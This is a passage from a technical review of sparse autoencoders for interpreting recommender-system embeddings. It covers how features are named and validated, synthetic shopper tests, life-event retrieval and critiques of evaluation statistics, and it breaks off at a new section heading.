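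To name a feature, Wang and colleagues take the ten cases in which it is most active. Each case is a user's history and the item the recommender ranks first for that user. They name the feature from five of these cases, then check the name on the other five plus five random cases in which the feature is inactive.

They then name the feature in one of two ways. One is to pick a term by TF-IDF, a score that is high for terms common in the descriptions of the feature's items but rare elsewhere. The other is to have a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, read the five cases with their activation levels from 0 to 10 and summarise in a sentence what the feature responds to.

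Some of the features have clear meanings. One SASRec feature on the grocery data responds to gluten-free baking mixes, and another to decaffeinated coffee pods. On MovieLens, there are features for *Star Trek* films and for romantic comedies such as *Notting Hill* and *Sleepless in Seattle*. On Last.FM, there are features for the Beatles, K-pop and Nordic folk music. SASRec receives only item identifiers, so these groupings come entirely from people's choices.

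The names can be wrong even when the grouping is clear. For one Yelp feature, the three example businesses are a restaurant that Yelp doesn't classify further, a French wine bar and a place with a beer garden, all in Philadelphia. The language model named the feature "fine dining restaurants that serve French-inspired cuisine", with a focus on wine. The word statistics included "Philadelphia", which is probably the better description because people mostly review restaurants in the city where they live.

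To check the names automatically, Wang and colleagues give the language model a name and one of the ten reserved cases and ask it to predict the activation level. A prediction above 5 counts as "active". A name passes if at least eight of the ten predictions are correct. For names from word statistics, they check whether the word occurs in the item's description. The table shows how many distinct names from the language model passed, first for the 64 raw coordinates and then for the 1,024 features.

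| Recommender | Amazon | MovieLens | Last.FM | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 5 / 110 | 2 / 138 | 4 / 138 | 5 / 63 |
| LightGCN | 2 / 130 | 8 / 92 | 3 / 138 | 2 / 74 |
| SASRec | 10 / 157 | 4 / 111 | 8 / 111 | 1 / 173 |
| TiMiRec | 10 / 193 | 7 / 81 | 11 / 227 | 3 / 141 |

Word statistics usually produced fewer passing names, from 14 to 131 per setting, while raw coordinates produced 0 to 9. Some entries in the table may be copying errors, because matrix factorisation has identical feature counts on MovieLens and Last.FM, and so does SASRec. The total number of distinct names is also the same on both datasets, at 1,019 for matrix factorisation and 970 for SASRec.

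RecSAE finds many more nameable concepts than there are nameable coordinates, but it also has sixteen times as many features as there are coordinates. Across all sixteen settings, 12.7 percent of features and 8.3 percent of raw coordinates received a passing name. In five settings, including LightGCN and TiMiRec on MovieLens, the raw coordinates had the higher rate. Repeated names count only once, so the true rate for features may be somewhat higher. Even so, the evidence that an individual feature is easier to name than an individual coordinate is much weaker than it appears from the raw counts.

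Wang and colleagues also report that more accurate recommenders produce more varied concepts. The MovieLens results don't fit this pattern. TiMiRec has the highest NDCG@10 there (0.1119) but the fewest passing names, while matrix factorisation has the most passing names and an NDCG@10 of only 0.0382.

Other measurements don't use the features' names. For each feature that passed, Wang and colleagues compared the item vectors of the two products that activate it most. In 15 of 16 settings, these vectors were more alike than those for raw coordinates. For matrix factorisation on groceries, for instance, the cosine similarity was 0.31 for the features and 0.18 for raw coordinates. This measure depends on the scale of the recommender's coordinates.

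They also put the rebuilt embeddings into the recommenders to see how much information the eight features had lost. On groceries and MovieLens, NDCG@10 fell by at most 12 percent, and for LightGCN on MovieLens it didn't fall at all. On Last.FM it fell by 21 to 24 percent in all four models, so about a fifth of their ranking quality depends on information the features leave out. An ordinary autoencoder with eight units did much worse on Last.FM, where SASRec's score dropped from 0.158 to 0.011.

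Allowing more features per user generally improved the reconstruction but left fewer features with names that passed. Wang and colleagues chose eight as a compromise. Matrix factorisation and LightGCN have only one embedding per user, so there is little data for each feature. MovieLens has 6,032 users after filtering, and each feature is active for only 47 of them on average.

### How much a passing name proves

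With only ten cases per feature, luck plays a large part. If someone guessed "active" or "inactive" by tossing a coin, the chance of at least eight correct answers would be

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 5.5%

This binomial calculation, which is not in Wang and colleagues' paper, implies that about 55 of every 1,000 features would pass by guessing alone. That is close to the 63 that passed for matrix factorisation on Yelp, but the counts for the other settings are further above 55.

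A coin flip may overstate how often the language model would pass by guessing. According to its instructions, most activations will be 0, so it may mostly guess "inactive", which passes less often than a coin flip because half of the cases are active. A guesser with a 10 percent chance of answering "active" would pass for about 5 features in 1,000.

Luck also affects real names. A name that allows correct predictions in 70 percent of all possible cases has a 38 percent chance of passing, and one that is right in 80 percent of cases has a 32 percent chance of failing. Testing on a different ten cases would therefore produce a different list of passing features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found this kind of instability in language models. For three of the four scoring methods they tested, the ten or twenty best-scoring features from two random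 draws of examples overlapped about as much as chance would predict.

More cases would not fix every problem, because the inactive ones are picked at random and are therefore easy. Suppose a feature responds only to *Star Trek* films, but the language model names it "science fiction". If one in ten recommended films is science fiction, the chance that at most two of the five inactive cases are science fiction is 99 percent. The name gets all five active cases right and almost always passes, even though the feature does not respond to most science fiction.

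Gao and colleagues describe the same failure in a language model. A feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that it was active on every "stop" scored well. In a recommender, testing on harder examples where the feature is inactive, such as science fiction films from outside the *Star Trek* series, would expose the error.

The active cases are also unrepresentative, since they are the ten strongest. A feature may respond to something broader or different at lower strengths. Wang and colleagues examined this on MovieLens and found that the named concept appeared more often in the top recommendation as activation rose, with no sharp cut-off. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives guidelines for writing descriptions that hold for a wider range of activations.

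The language model may also get the answers right without using the name. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied tests that show a passage with some words marked and ask whether the marked words fit a feature's description. A rule that only checked whether the middle word was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9 percent over 500 features of GPT-2, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because the stored tests don't include them.

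RecSAE's check uses a different format, so it may not have this flaw. But it would be easy to add the control Chen suggests, which is to give each feature another feature's name and count how many still pass.

Wang and colleagues asked three experts on recommenders to rate 100 of the names from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (highly similar), and the average was 3.89. However, the names came only from features that had passed the automatic check. The rating therefore doesn't apply to the large majority of features, which failed, and it can't show how many good names the check rejected. The experts also saw only items that activate the feature, so they couldn't tell if a name was too broad.

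The experts agreed only modestly, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.36, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa is often low when nearly all the ratings are the same, so this score is less of a problem than it looks.

### Preserving the predicted scores

RecSAE's autoencoder learns to reconstruct the numbers in a user embedding, regardless of how the recommender uses them. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong goal for a recommender, where relevance comes from the interaction between separate user and item embeddings.

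Suppose two films differ by 20 on the first coordinate and by 0.2 on the second. An error of 0.1 in the user's first coordinate changes the gap between their scores by 2, while the same error in her second coordinate changes it by only 0.02. The squared error of the embedding is 0.01 in both cases, so ordinary training treats the two errors as equally bad. If the autoencoder also rebuilds the film's embedding, the two sets of errors combine. With an error of ε in the user vector p and δ in the film vector q, the new score is

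(p + ε)·(q + δ) = p·q + ε·q + p·δ + ε·δ

Arviv and colleagues therefore add a term that compares the recommender's scores before and after reconstruction:

reconstruction loss = α ‖e − ẽ‖² + β × average (ŷ − ỹ)²

Here e is a user or item embedding, ẽ is its reconstruction, ŷ is the original score for a user and an item, and ỹ is the score computed from their reconstructed embeddings. The average runs over a random sample of user–item pairs. The recommender stays frozen, but the gradient of the score error passes back through it to the autoencoder, which learns which reconstruction errors affect the score.

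To keep the features sparse, they combine an L1 penalty with a penalty on how active each feature is on average:

ρ log(ρ / p) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ) / (1 − p))

The target is ρ, and p is the feature's average activation over a batch of embeddings. The penalty is zero when p equals ρ and grows without limit as p approaches zero. This discourages dead features, which is why Arviv and colleagues chose the penalty over Top-k.

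They tested matrix factorisation and its neural variant NCF on MovieLens 1M and on Last.FM, where they grouped tracks by artist. Their autoencoders are much smaller than RecSAE's, with 22 features for 20 coordinates on MovieLens and only 70 features for 100 coordinates on Last.FM. The experiments test whether sparsity and the score loss can find better axes than the original coordinates. They hardly test superposition, since the directions of 70 features could all be at right angles in a space of 100.

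GPT-4.5 named a feature if it recognised a common theme in the feature's most active items. Arviv and colleagues then measured purity, the share of a feature's top items whose catalogue labels match the feature's name. A dash means they found no feature for the concept.

| Film concept | Matrix factorisation, top 10 | Top 50 | NCF, top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's | 90% | 88% | 100% | 98% |
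| Drama | 100% | 98% | 80% | 65% |
| Action | 90% | 60% | – | – |
| Adventure | 80% | 70% | – | – |
| Animation | 40% | 48% | 100% | 76% |
| Comedy | 100% | 100% | 90% | 66% |
| Horror | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Romance | 100% | 74% | 90% | 72% |
| Science fiction | 100% | 100% | 70% | 64% |
| Thriller | 80% | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Crime | 80% | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Golden Age | 100% | 98% | 80% | 80% |
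| 1990s drama | 90% | 76% | 100% | 86% |
| 1990s comedy | 100% | 78% | 100% | 92% |
| 1990s action | 100% | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| 1980s comedy | – | – | 100% | 86% |

The missing concepts suggest that the two recommenders divide films differently. NCF has no feature for action in general, but it has a very pure one for action films of the 1990s.

| Music concept | Matrix factorisation, top 10 | Top 50 | NCF, top 10 | Top 50 |
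|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic | 100% | 82% | 100% | 76% |
| Metal | 100% | 92% | 100% | 82% |
| Folk | 90% | 68% | 100% | 76% |
| Trance | 100% | 72% | – | – |
| Country | 100% | 56% | 100% | 40% |
| Hardcore | 95% | 96% | 90% | 68% |
| Reggae | 100% | 60% | – | – |
| Pop | 80% | 68% | 90% | 70% |
| Rock | 100% | 92% | 100% | 78% |
| Emo | – | – | 95% | 64% |

No share of ten artists can be 95 percent, so two of these entries must be wrong unless they are averages over more than one feature.

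In every model, Arviv and colleagues also found a feature that responds to popularity rather than to a style. On MovieLens with NCF, the ten films that activate it most strongly are on average in the top 1.04 percent by popularity. Genre labels would not have revealed this feature, so splitting embeddings into sparse features has an advantage over probing for a fixed list of attributes.

A high purity score is easier to achieve than it may seem. GPT-4.5 named each feature by looking at the most active items, and the purity score also tests the name on the most active items, without reserving separate cases as RecSAE does. Common genres also score higher by chance. If 40 percent of a catalogue were dramas, ten random films would have an expected purity of 40 percent for drama. And purity doesn't measure how much of a concept a feature covers, so a feature that responded to only fifty of several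 hundred comedies could still score 100 percent.

If each concept corresponds to one feature, the tables and the popularity features cover at most 16 of the 22 features on MovieLens, but only 10 of the 70 on Last.FM.

The added score term improved the reconstructed recommendations. On MovieLens, Arviv and colleagues compared each user's original top 30 films with the top 30 from the rebuilt embeddings. They measured how much the two lists overlapped, giving more weight to the highest places, and how well their order agreed. Overlap and order agreement were both poor without the score term (β = 0) and improved as β increased.

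However, the gains shrank at high values of β, and more features were active at once. Each feature's top items were most similar to one another at intermediate values. A researcher who wants features that are easy to name may therefore have to accept a less faithful copy of the recommender.

They also arranged the features in nested groups, a design known as a Matryoshka autoencoder. The first group has to rebuild the embedding on its own, and each later group adds detail. This made little difference on MovieLens. On Last.FM, early features responded to broad audiences, such as mainstream metal listeners, and later ones to niches such as Nordic melodic death metal.

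Finally, they edited some features to see whether the recommendations would change. When they increased one genre feature in Bob Dylan's item embedding, he moved into the top 30 for listeners of metal, electronic music and contemporary pop who had shown no interest in him. Other edits moved children's films up for users under eighteen and suppressed horror for sensitive users. These edits show that the features affect the scores, but the Dylan edit changes how the model represents an artist, so it doesn't show what the model has stored about a listener.

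### Names for tastes and names for people

Both methods use items to name features. RecSAE analyses user embeddings, but it names a feature from the items the recommender ranks first when the feature is active, along with the users' histories. Arviv and colleagues use the items that activate the feature most. The names therefore describe tastes, such as "gluten-free baking" or "horror", and neither method gives a language model information about who the buyers are.

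Alfasi and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 50 features on the item embeddings of an Amazon fashion recommender. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the features using product categories, and six of them responded mainly to women's clothing, lingerie and shoes. Alfasi and colleagues call these "gender" features, but after changing the features' strengths, they concluded that the six encode preferences for particular kinds of women's clothing rather than a general gender label.

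To name a feature after a user attribute, a researcher would have to compare its activity across groups of labelled users, such as men and women in MovieLens 1M. If a "horror" feature were three times as active among men under 25 as among other users, it would help predict a user's age and gender, but "horror" would still be the better name, because many older women who like horror films would activate it too.

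## Testing whether sparse features are real

A sparse autoencoder returns features for any set of vectors, so finding one that someone can label "new parent" doesn't show that the recommender had such a concept. Nobody has a list of a real recommender's concepts to check the features against. But a researcher can simulate a shop whose customers have known interests, compare features with facts about users that were left out of the analysis, or test how well features with random directions do. Kozaczuk and colleagues use all three tests, although they test random directions only on artificial data.

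### Why an average of purchases is a mixture

They begin with a simple model of shopping. It contains a fixed set of "behavioural modes", such as dog lover or new parent, and each mode is a probability distribution over products. Each user has a few modes, with weights that add up to 1. For every purchase, she picks one of her modes at random according to the weights, and then picks a product from it:

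P(product) = w₁P₁(product) + w₂P₂(product) + … + wₖPₖ(product)

If her embedding is the average of the vectors of everything she bought, its expected value is

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

where d₁ is the average vector of the products that people buy in the first mode, and so on. The earlier embedding of (0.88, 0.24), for instance, is what one would expect from a user who makes 70 percent of her purchases as a dog owner and 30 percent as a new parent. Averaging alone produces this sum, without the recommender having to learn how to pack concepts together.

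The argument assumes that purchases don't depend on one another, but someone who has just bought a cot is unlikely to buy a second. It also assumes that modes exist and that each user has only a few, so it can't be evidence for either. And it gives only the expected value of a user's embedding, so the actual embedding of a user with five purchases may be far from that value.

SASRec and BERT4Rec use attention layers instead of averaging fixed product vectors. These layers make the vector at each position depend on the other items, so wipes bought among nappies may get a different vector from wipes bought among camping gear. For these models, Kozaczuk and colleagues assume that each position's vector is a sum of feature directions, and that the average strength of each feature changes linearly with the user's mix of modes. They then average over all positions. SASRec ranks items using the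 last position alone, and they only conjecture that its vector still reflects the modes.

They also allow modes of any size, since "dog lover" could be split into owners of puppies and owners of old dogs. If a transformer produces finer features than expected, these count as modes too. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute on real data, because almost any feature shared by a recognisable group of users would fit it. With artificial data, the modes are fixed in advance, so other features can't be counted as modes afterwards.

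### A shop with 75 known interests

For the artificial shop, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 75 modes, including vinyl collector, new parent and fermentation hobbyist. Kozaczuk and colleagues gave each of 100,000 users two to six modes with random weights, and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write matching purchase histories. The median history had about 55 orders, and 5 to 20 percent of each user's orders were noise unrelated to their modes.

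They made two kinds of embeddings from these histories. For the first, they used a text model to turn each product name into a vector, averaged the vectors, and projected the result onto 16 to 128 random directions. These embeddings fit the equation almost by design and involve no recommender. For the second, they trained SASRec on the histories and averaged its outputs over all positions to get 256-coordinate embeddings. They shuffled each history first, because their model of shopping has no order. This probably made the test easier than a real one, since the attention layers had no meaningful order to learn from.

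The autoencoder had 300 features, and training adjusted its penalty until the average number of active features matched the true average number of modes per user. A researcher with real data wouldn't know the true average.

A mode counts as recovered if some feature's direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the mode's true direction. A separate measure, agreement with users' mixtures, assigns each feature to the mode whose weights it correlates with best, adds up the feature strengths for each mode, and takes the cosine similarity between these totals and the user's true weights. The ceiling in the table comes from a linear regression that had access to the true weights. The third column gives the median correlation between a feature and its best-matching mode.

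| Method, on SASRec embeddings | Agreement with mixtures | Median correlation | Modes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ceiling | 0.78 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.58 | 0.28 | 97% |
| Sparse autoencoder, similar features merged | 0.54 | 0.54 | 95% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.53 | 0.62 | 59% |
| K-means | 0.45 | 0.30 | 52% |
| Topic model on raw purchases | 0.37 | 0.27 | – |
| Principal component analysis | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0% |

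Independent component analysis (ICA) computes coordinates that are as statistically independent as possible. K-means sorts users into clusters and describes each user by her similarity to the cluster centres. Principal component analysis uses perpendicular axes, which can't line up with modes that overlap.

The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 modes, many more than any other method. It was much less accurate at identifying individual users' modes. If a user had three modes in equal parts, and a method assigned her two of them plus two she didn't have, all at equal strength, the agreement would be 0.58.

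Both results can hold because recovering a mode is easier than estimating how much of it each user has. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so one feature lying between two similar modes could count as a match for both. Even with perfect directions, the encoder would still have to estimate each user's mix of modes from directions that overlap. Part of the shortfall comes from SASRec, since even the regression reached only 0.78. But the true weights, which wouldn't be available for real customers, helped to assign features to modes. The test is therefore good evidence that the features point towards interests in the data, but weaker evidence that a feature's value shows how strong a customer's interest is.

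An embedding with 256 coordinates has room for 75 directions at right angles, so the main test doesn't require superposition. Kozaczuk and colleagues therefore also trained a SASRec with only 64 coordinates. The ceiling fell to 0.58, and the autoencoder's agreement fell to 0.41, compared with 0.36 for ICA. The autoencoder still recovered 71 percent of the modes, while ICA recovered none. This test gives better evidence than the main one that sparse autoencoders can separate interests that share directions in a trained recommender.

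### Why merging features doubled the correlation

On the averaged product vectors with 128 coordinates, the median correlation between a feature and its best-matching mode was about 0.35. It rose to about 0.70 after Kozaczuk and colleagues merged features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.45. The initial correlation was low because of feature splitting, in which several features each represent part of one concept.

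With 300 features and 75 modes, there are four features per mode on average. Suppose 20 of 100 users are dog owners, and four features each respond to a different five of them. Each feature's correlation with dog ownership is then only 0.46, although the sum of the four matches it perfectly. The sparsity penalty can encourage such splits, because a feature whose direction exactly matches a small group of similar users reconstructs their embeddings with less total activation than a broader feature combined with others.

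Merging can combine features that represent different concepts, because real concepts can also have similar directions. On the SASRec embeddings, merging raised the median correlation from 0.28 to 0.54, but it lowered agreement with users' mixtures from 0.58 to 0.54 and slightly reduced the number of modes recovered. Some of the merged features probably belonged to different modes.

ICA did better than the autoencoder when each mode had to be represented by a single feature. For each mode, Kozaczuk and colleagues chose the feature that best ranked the users who had it. If n users had the mode, they measured purity as the share of the feature's n top-ranked users who had it. On averaged product vectors with 128 coordinates, purity was 0.75 for ICA, 0.53 for the merged autoencoder, 0.39 for K-means and 0.28 for the raw coordinates.

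They attribute ICA's lead to how they built the data. The artificial users' modes are independent of one another, as ICA assumes. ICA also had exactly 75 components, which made it less likely to split a mode. Real interests are correlated, and nobody knows how many there are, so this lead may not carry over to a real shop. But the autoencoder also had an advantage, because its penalty was set using the true number of modes per user.

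### Finding new parents from their purchases

The life-event survey in Open e-commerce provides an independent check on sparse features. Kozaczuk and colleagues counted each person's purchases in 1,864 product categories over six-month windows, then used a matrix decomposition to compress the counts into 128-dimensional embeddings. They trained an autoencoder with 512 features on these embeddings, with about 23 features active at a time.

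Claude Sonnet 4.6 named each feature after comparing ten people who activated it strongly with ten who didn't activate it. When someone enters a query such as "new parents", a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rates each feature's relevance from 0 to 10 based on its name. The system keeps features rated 5 or higher and ranks people by the weighted sum of those features' strengths. It never trains on the survey answers.

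Lift measures how much better than chance the top of this ranking is. Of the 4,373 people in the life-event test, 226, or 5.2 percent, had become parents in 2021. If 62 of the 226 highest-ranked people were new parents, that would be 27.4 percent, and the lift would be 27.4/5.2, or about 5.3. AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC used for the probes, takes the whole ranking into account. It is the probability that a random new parent ranks above a random person who isn't one. Coverage is the share of the people sought who receive a score above zero.

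| Task | Method | Lift | AUROC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life events | Sparse autoencoder | 5.30 | 0.715 | 88% |
| Life events | ICA | 4.75 | 0.713 | 93% |
| Life events | K-means | 4.29 | 0.676 | 74% |
| Life events | Text comparison | 2.13 | 0.636 | 100% |
| Product interests | Sparse autoencoder | 1.93 | 0.705 | 74% |
| Product interests | ICA | 1.86 | 0.695 | 77% |
| Product interests | K-means | 1.85 | 0.680 | 61% |
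| Product interests | Text comparison | 1.39 | 0.633 | 100% |

The text comparison measures how similar the query is to the names of the categories each person bought from, without using the embeddings. For the six product interests, such as gardening and coffee, the task is to predict later purchases from those made before 2021.

The life-event figures average the results for new parents and recent movers, which hides a large difference between the two groups. Since 21.5 percent of people had moved, even a perfect ranking of movers would have a lift of only 4.65. The average is 5.30, so the lift for new parents must be at least 5.95, and it is probably well above that.

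The result for new parents is good evidence that purchase embeddings encode a user attribute that nobody entered. It doesn't show that the system can predict parenthood, because the life-event test uses purchases from 2021 onwards, when the parents may already have been buying baby products. Other life events might be harder to find. Kozaczuk and colleagues left out events such as divorce and changing jobs because too few people reported them or purchases didn't change with them.

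The result is weaker evidence on whether the autoencoder's features are the right ones. ICA ties with the autoencoder on AUROC and comes fairly close on lift. In a repeat of one training run, Kozaczuk and colleagues had the open model Llama 3.3 70B name the features instead, and the autoencoder's lead over ICA in life-event lift fell from 0.32 to about 0.03. Much of the lead therefore seems to depend on how a language model names and selects features.

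### Films, clusters and demographic labels

On MovieLens 1M, Kozaczuk and colleagues trained autoencoders with 1,024 features on averaged SASRec and BERT4Rec outputs and compared them with K-means on 32 queries, such as "fans of Alfred Hitchcock films". Users counted as fans if they had rated at least three films on the query's list. With SASRec, the autoencoder had a lift of 2.53 and an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 2.16 and 0.678 for K-means. With BERT4Rec, K-means was slightly ahead on both. None of these differences was statistically significant. The autoencoder had a clear advantage in coverage, giving a score to about 98 percent of the fans, compared with 81 to 85 percent for K-means.

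Kozaczuk and colleagues argue that K-means does well because its cluster centres approximate the same underlying modes. That may be right, but if clustering users works equally well, the test can't show that the autoencoder found the model's own concepts.

They also point out that the autoencoder's directions are nearly perpendicular, while the cluster centres overlap. On SASRec, the average absolute cosine between two directions is 0.06 to 0.08. Random directions in 256 coordinates would average about 0.05, so being nearly perpendicular is not evidence of learned structure. They also chose the sparsity penalty partly to keep the directions perpendicular.

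The autoencoder's features do describe groups with less repetition than K-means clusters. For viewers of the *Jurassic Park* films, the names of the five most characteristic K-means clusters all referred to comedies or light dramas, while those of the autoencoder's five features covered thrillers, action, comedy, sequels and science fiction. Across five small audiences, K-means used 2.2 features for each distinct pattern of activity, compared with one for the autoencoder.

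Some features tracked how many films a person had watched rather than which ones. To find these, Kozaczuk and colleagues compared the users who activated each feature most strongly with users who had watched about as many films but didn't activate it. If no genre or period was more common in the first group, they renamed the feature "heavy-watcher engagement axis". Such a feature may be real even though its original name was wrong, and comparing users with similar activity levels is an easy way to catch the mistake.

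The film queries are partly circular, because the lists of fans come from titles, and the model that names the features also reads summaries of the users' film histories. Kozaczuk and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 14 groups of users defined by age, gender and occupation, which the analysis had not used. SASRec had an AUROC of 0.58 and a lift of 2.00, and BERT4Rec had 0.60 and 2.06. The text comparison had an AUROC of only 0.54 and a lift of 1.28. K-means also beat the text comparison, so the advantage isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

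These scores show that the named features carry some information about who the users are, but not much. A feature could track students well and still fail this test if its name mentions only late-night comedies and the language model doesn't connect those with students. A low score therefore doesn't mean the embedding contains little demographic information. Probes trained on labels measure that better.

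### Random directions with good scores

In language models, autoencoders with almost random features do surprisingly well on standard tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compares ordinary autoencoders trained on the internal vectors of Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions. The first keeps every feature's direction fixed at its random starting value. The second lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The third fixes the encoder at random values, so training can't choose which inputs activate a feature.

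The table shows results for one type of autoencoder with 160 active features. Probing measures how accurately a single feature predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Editing measures whether swapping feature values changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
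| Directions kept near a random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a naming test similar to RecSAE's, features kept close to their random starting values scored 0.88, while fully trained features scored 0.90. With more than 70,000 features, some will match a given concept by chance. Being able to name a high share of features is therefore weak evidence of learned concepts, unless random features do much worse on the same test.

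Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the restricted versions "match" trained autoencoders. The trained ones explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The 0.8 limit is also looser than it sounds, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true concept perpendicular to that start. But when they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with such a concept, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. They present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as proof that the method fails.

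Kozaczuk and colleagues replied by using their artificial shop to test the version whose directions stay near their random starting points. It did about as well as the ordinary autoencoder only when the embeddings were very small. With 16 coordinates and 300 features, or about 19 features per coordinate, random directions cover the space fairly densely.

The reply holds for artificial users at moderate numbers of features per coordinate. Kozaczuk and colleagues omitted the random comparison on the purchase and film data, which have four features per coordinate, arguing that the problem doesn't arise at that ratio. They were extrapolating from the artificial shop, and running the comparison would have tested the claim directly. RecSAE needs such a comparison even more, because it has 16 features per coordinate, close to the range where the random version did about as well.

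The two groups also disagree about how well autoencoders recover known features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 coordinates, with about 20 of the features active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, the four types explained 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth type, Top-k, which RecSAE uses, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, Top-k recovered 99.9 percent and the other three recovered almost none.

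The test behind these results was harder, which probably explains much of the gap between them and the 73 modes out of 75. It had 32 features per coordinate, while the artificial shop never had more than five modes per coordinate. Nobody has measured how many separate interests a real recommender stores, so it is unclear which test is the better guide. If the number is large, an autoencoder is most likely to miss the rare interests.

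### Interests that cancel out

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that autoencoders generally can't recover overlapping features fully. In one example, three features share two coordinates. In film terms, suppose the first coordinate represents only a liking for documentaries, while horror and romance point in opposite directions on the second. Someone with strengths of 0.5 for documentaries, 1.0 for horror and 0.8 for romance has the embedding (0.5, 0.2), because romance cancels most of the horror. The best autoencoder of the kind they study returns 0.5 for documentaries, 0.2 for horror and nothing for romance, so documentaries appear to be this person's strongest interest when they are actually the weakest.

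No other method could fix this using the embedding alone, because a person with a slight liking for horror and none for romance also has the embedding (0.5, 0.2). The recommender has already lost the difference between the two users. The linear ceiling in the artificial shop is useful because it separates much of what the embedding has lost from what the autoencoder fails to extract.

Cui and colleagues show that recovery becomes exact when features are so rare that almost every vector contains at most one. Their proof covers autoencoders that use the same weights to encode and decode and have no L1 penalty, so it doesn't strictly apply to those Kozaczuk and colleagues trained. But the artificial shoppers had about four modes each, which is far from that condition, so the theory would lead us to expect the autoencoder to capture their mixtures imperfectly, as it did.

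As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues suggest giving coordinates that mix many concepts less weight in the reconstruction error. On a small language model, this raised the average score on a naming test by 3.8 percentage points. The reweighting can't recover interests that have already cancelled out.

### Absorption and nested dictionaries

Splitting divides one concept among several features. In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose an embedding stores science fiction along (1, 0) and a further interest in *Star Trek* along (0, 1), and every *Star Trek* fan likes science fiction. The autoencoder could reconstruct a fan's embedding, (1, 1), with both features at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single feature along (1, 1) needs a strength of only 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The "science fiction" feature then stays off for *Star Trek* fans,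 even though they all like science fiction.

This makes a zero hard to interpret. Someone who used the "science fiction" feature to find fans of the genre would miss the *Star Trek* fans, even though the feature is active only for people who like science fiction. Checking the feature's name against randomly chosen inactive cases would rarely reveal these misses.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting and absorption in autoencoders for language models, using features for the first letter of a word. To detect splitting, it predicted the letter from the best single feature and then from the best two, and counted a large improvement as a split. Both problems were more common in sparser autoencoders, and absorption was also more common in those with more features. Adding features to capture rarer tastes may therefore make the features for general tastes less reliable.

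The nested dictionaries of Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to prevent absorption. In the one that Alfasi and colleagues trained on their fashion recommender's item embeddings, which have 20 coordinates, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the first five features, the first ten, and so on up to all 50:

loss = α₅‖x − x̂₅‖² + α₁₀‖x − x̂₁₀‖² + … + α₅₀‖x − x̂₅₀‖² + penalties

Here x̂₅ is the reconstruction from the first five features, and α₅ sets its weight. The penalties keep the features sparse and preserve the recommender's scores. If "science fiction" were among the first five features and "Star Trek" came later, turning "science fiction" off for *Star Trek* films would make the early reconstructions worse. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature on.

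The nested version preserved the recommender's rankings about as well as an ordinary sparse autoencoder, with an NDCG@10 of 0.0033 against 0.0032. The two versions' top-ten lists for 20 users overlapped by 87.5 percent on average. Alfasi and colleagues also found that the features progressed from broad to specific. The first 22 mostly got labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", and the last 14 got labels for particular kinds of clothing, footwear and accessories. Items that activated a later feature also tended to have vectors more similar to one another.

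The training procedure should produce this order, but the order isn't evidence that absorption has decreased. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder covers ranking quality, which absorption doesn't necessarily affect. A label that fits nearly everything in a fashion shop also gives little information, so the features meant to be general may not correspond to any concept. The order also has exceptions, such as feature 3, which is one of the earliest but is among the six that respond mainly to women's products.

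### Training the autoencoder again

If a feature is part of what the recommender learned, a second autoencoder trained on the same embeddings should also find it. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the random starting point as a known weakness of sparse autoencoders, and cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features.

In the artificial shop, each training run on the same SASRec embeddings recovered between 97 and 100 percent of the modes. For the real data, Kozaczuk and colleagues averaged their retrieval scores over several training runs. This shows that the scores are fairly stable, but not that the runs produced the same features. One run could split dog owners by the brand of food they buy and another by how often they buy it, and both could find dog owners equally well.

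Researchers could check this by matching each feature in one run to the most similar direction in the next, and keeping only those that reappear. A stricter test would also retrain the recommender from different random starting values. Its coordinates would no longer line up with the old ones, so researchers would have to match features by which users activate them. If a "new parent" feature picked out the same people after both the recommender and the decomposition were retrained, it would be much harder to dismiss as an accident of one decomposition.

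## Changing a feature to see what the recommender does

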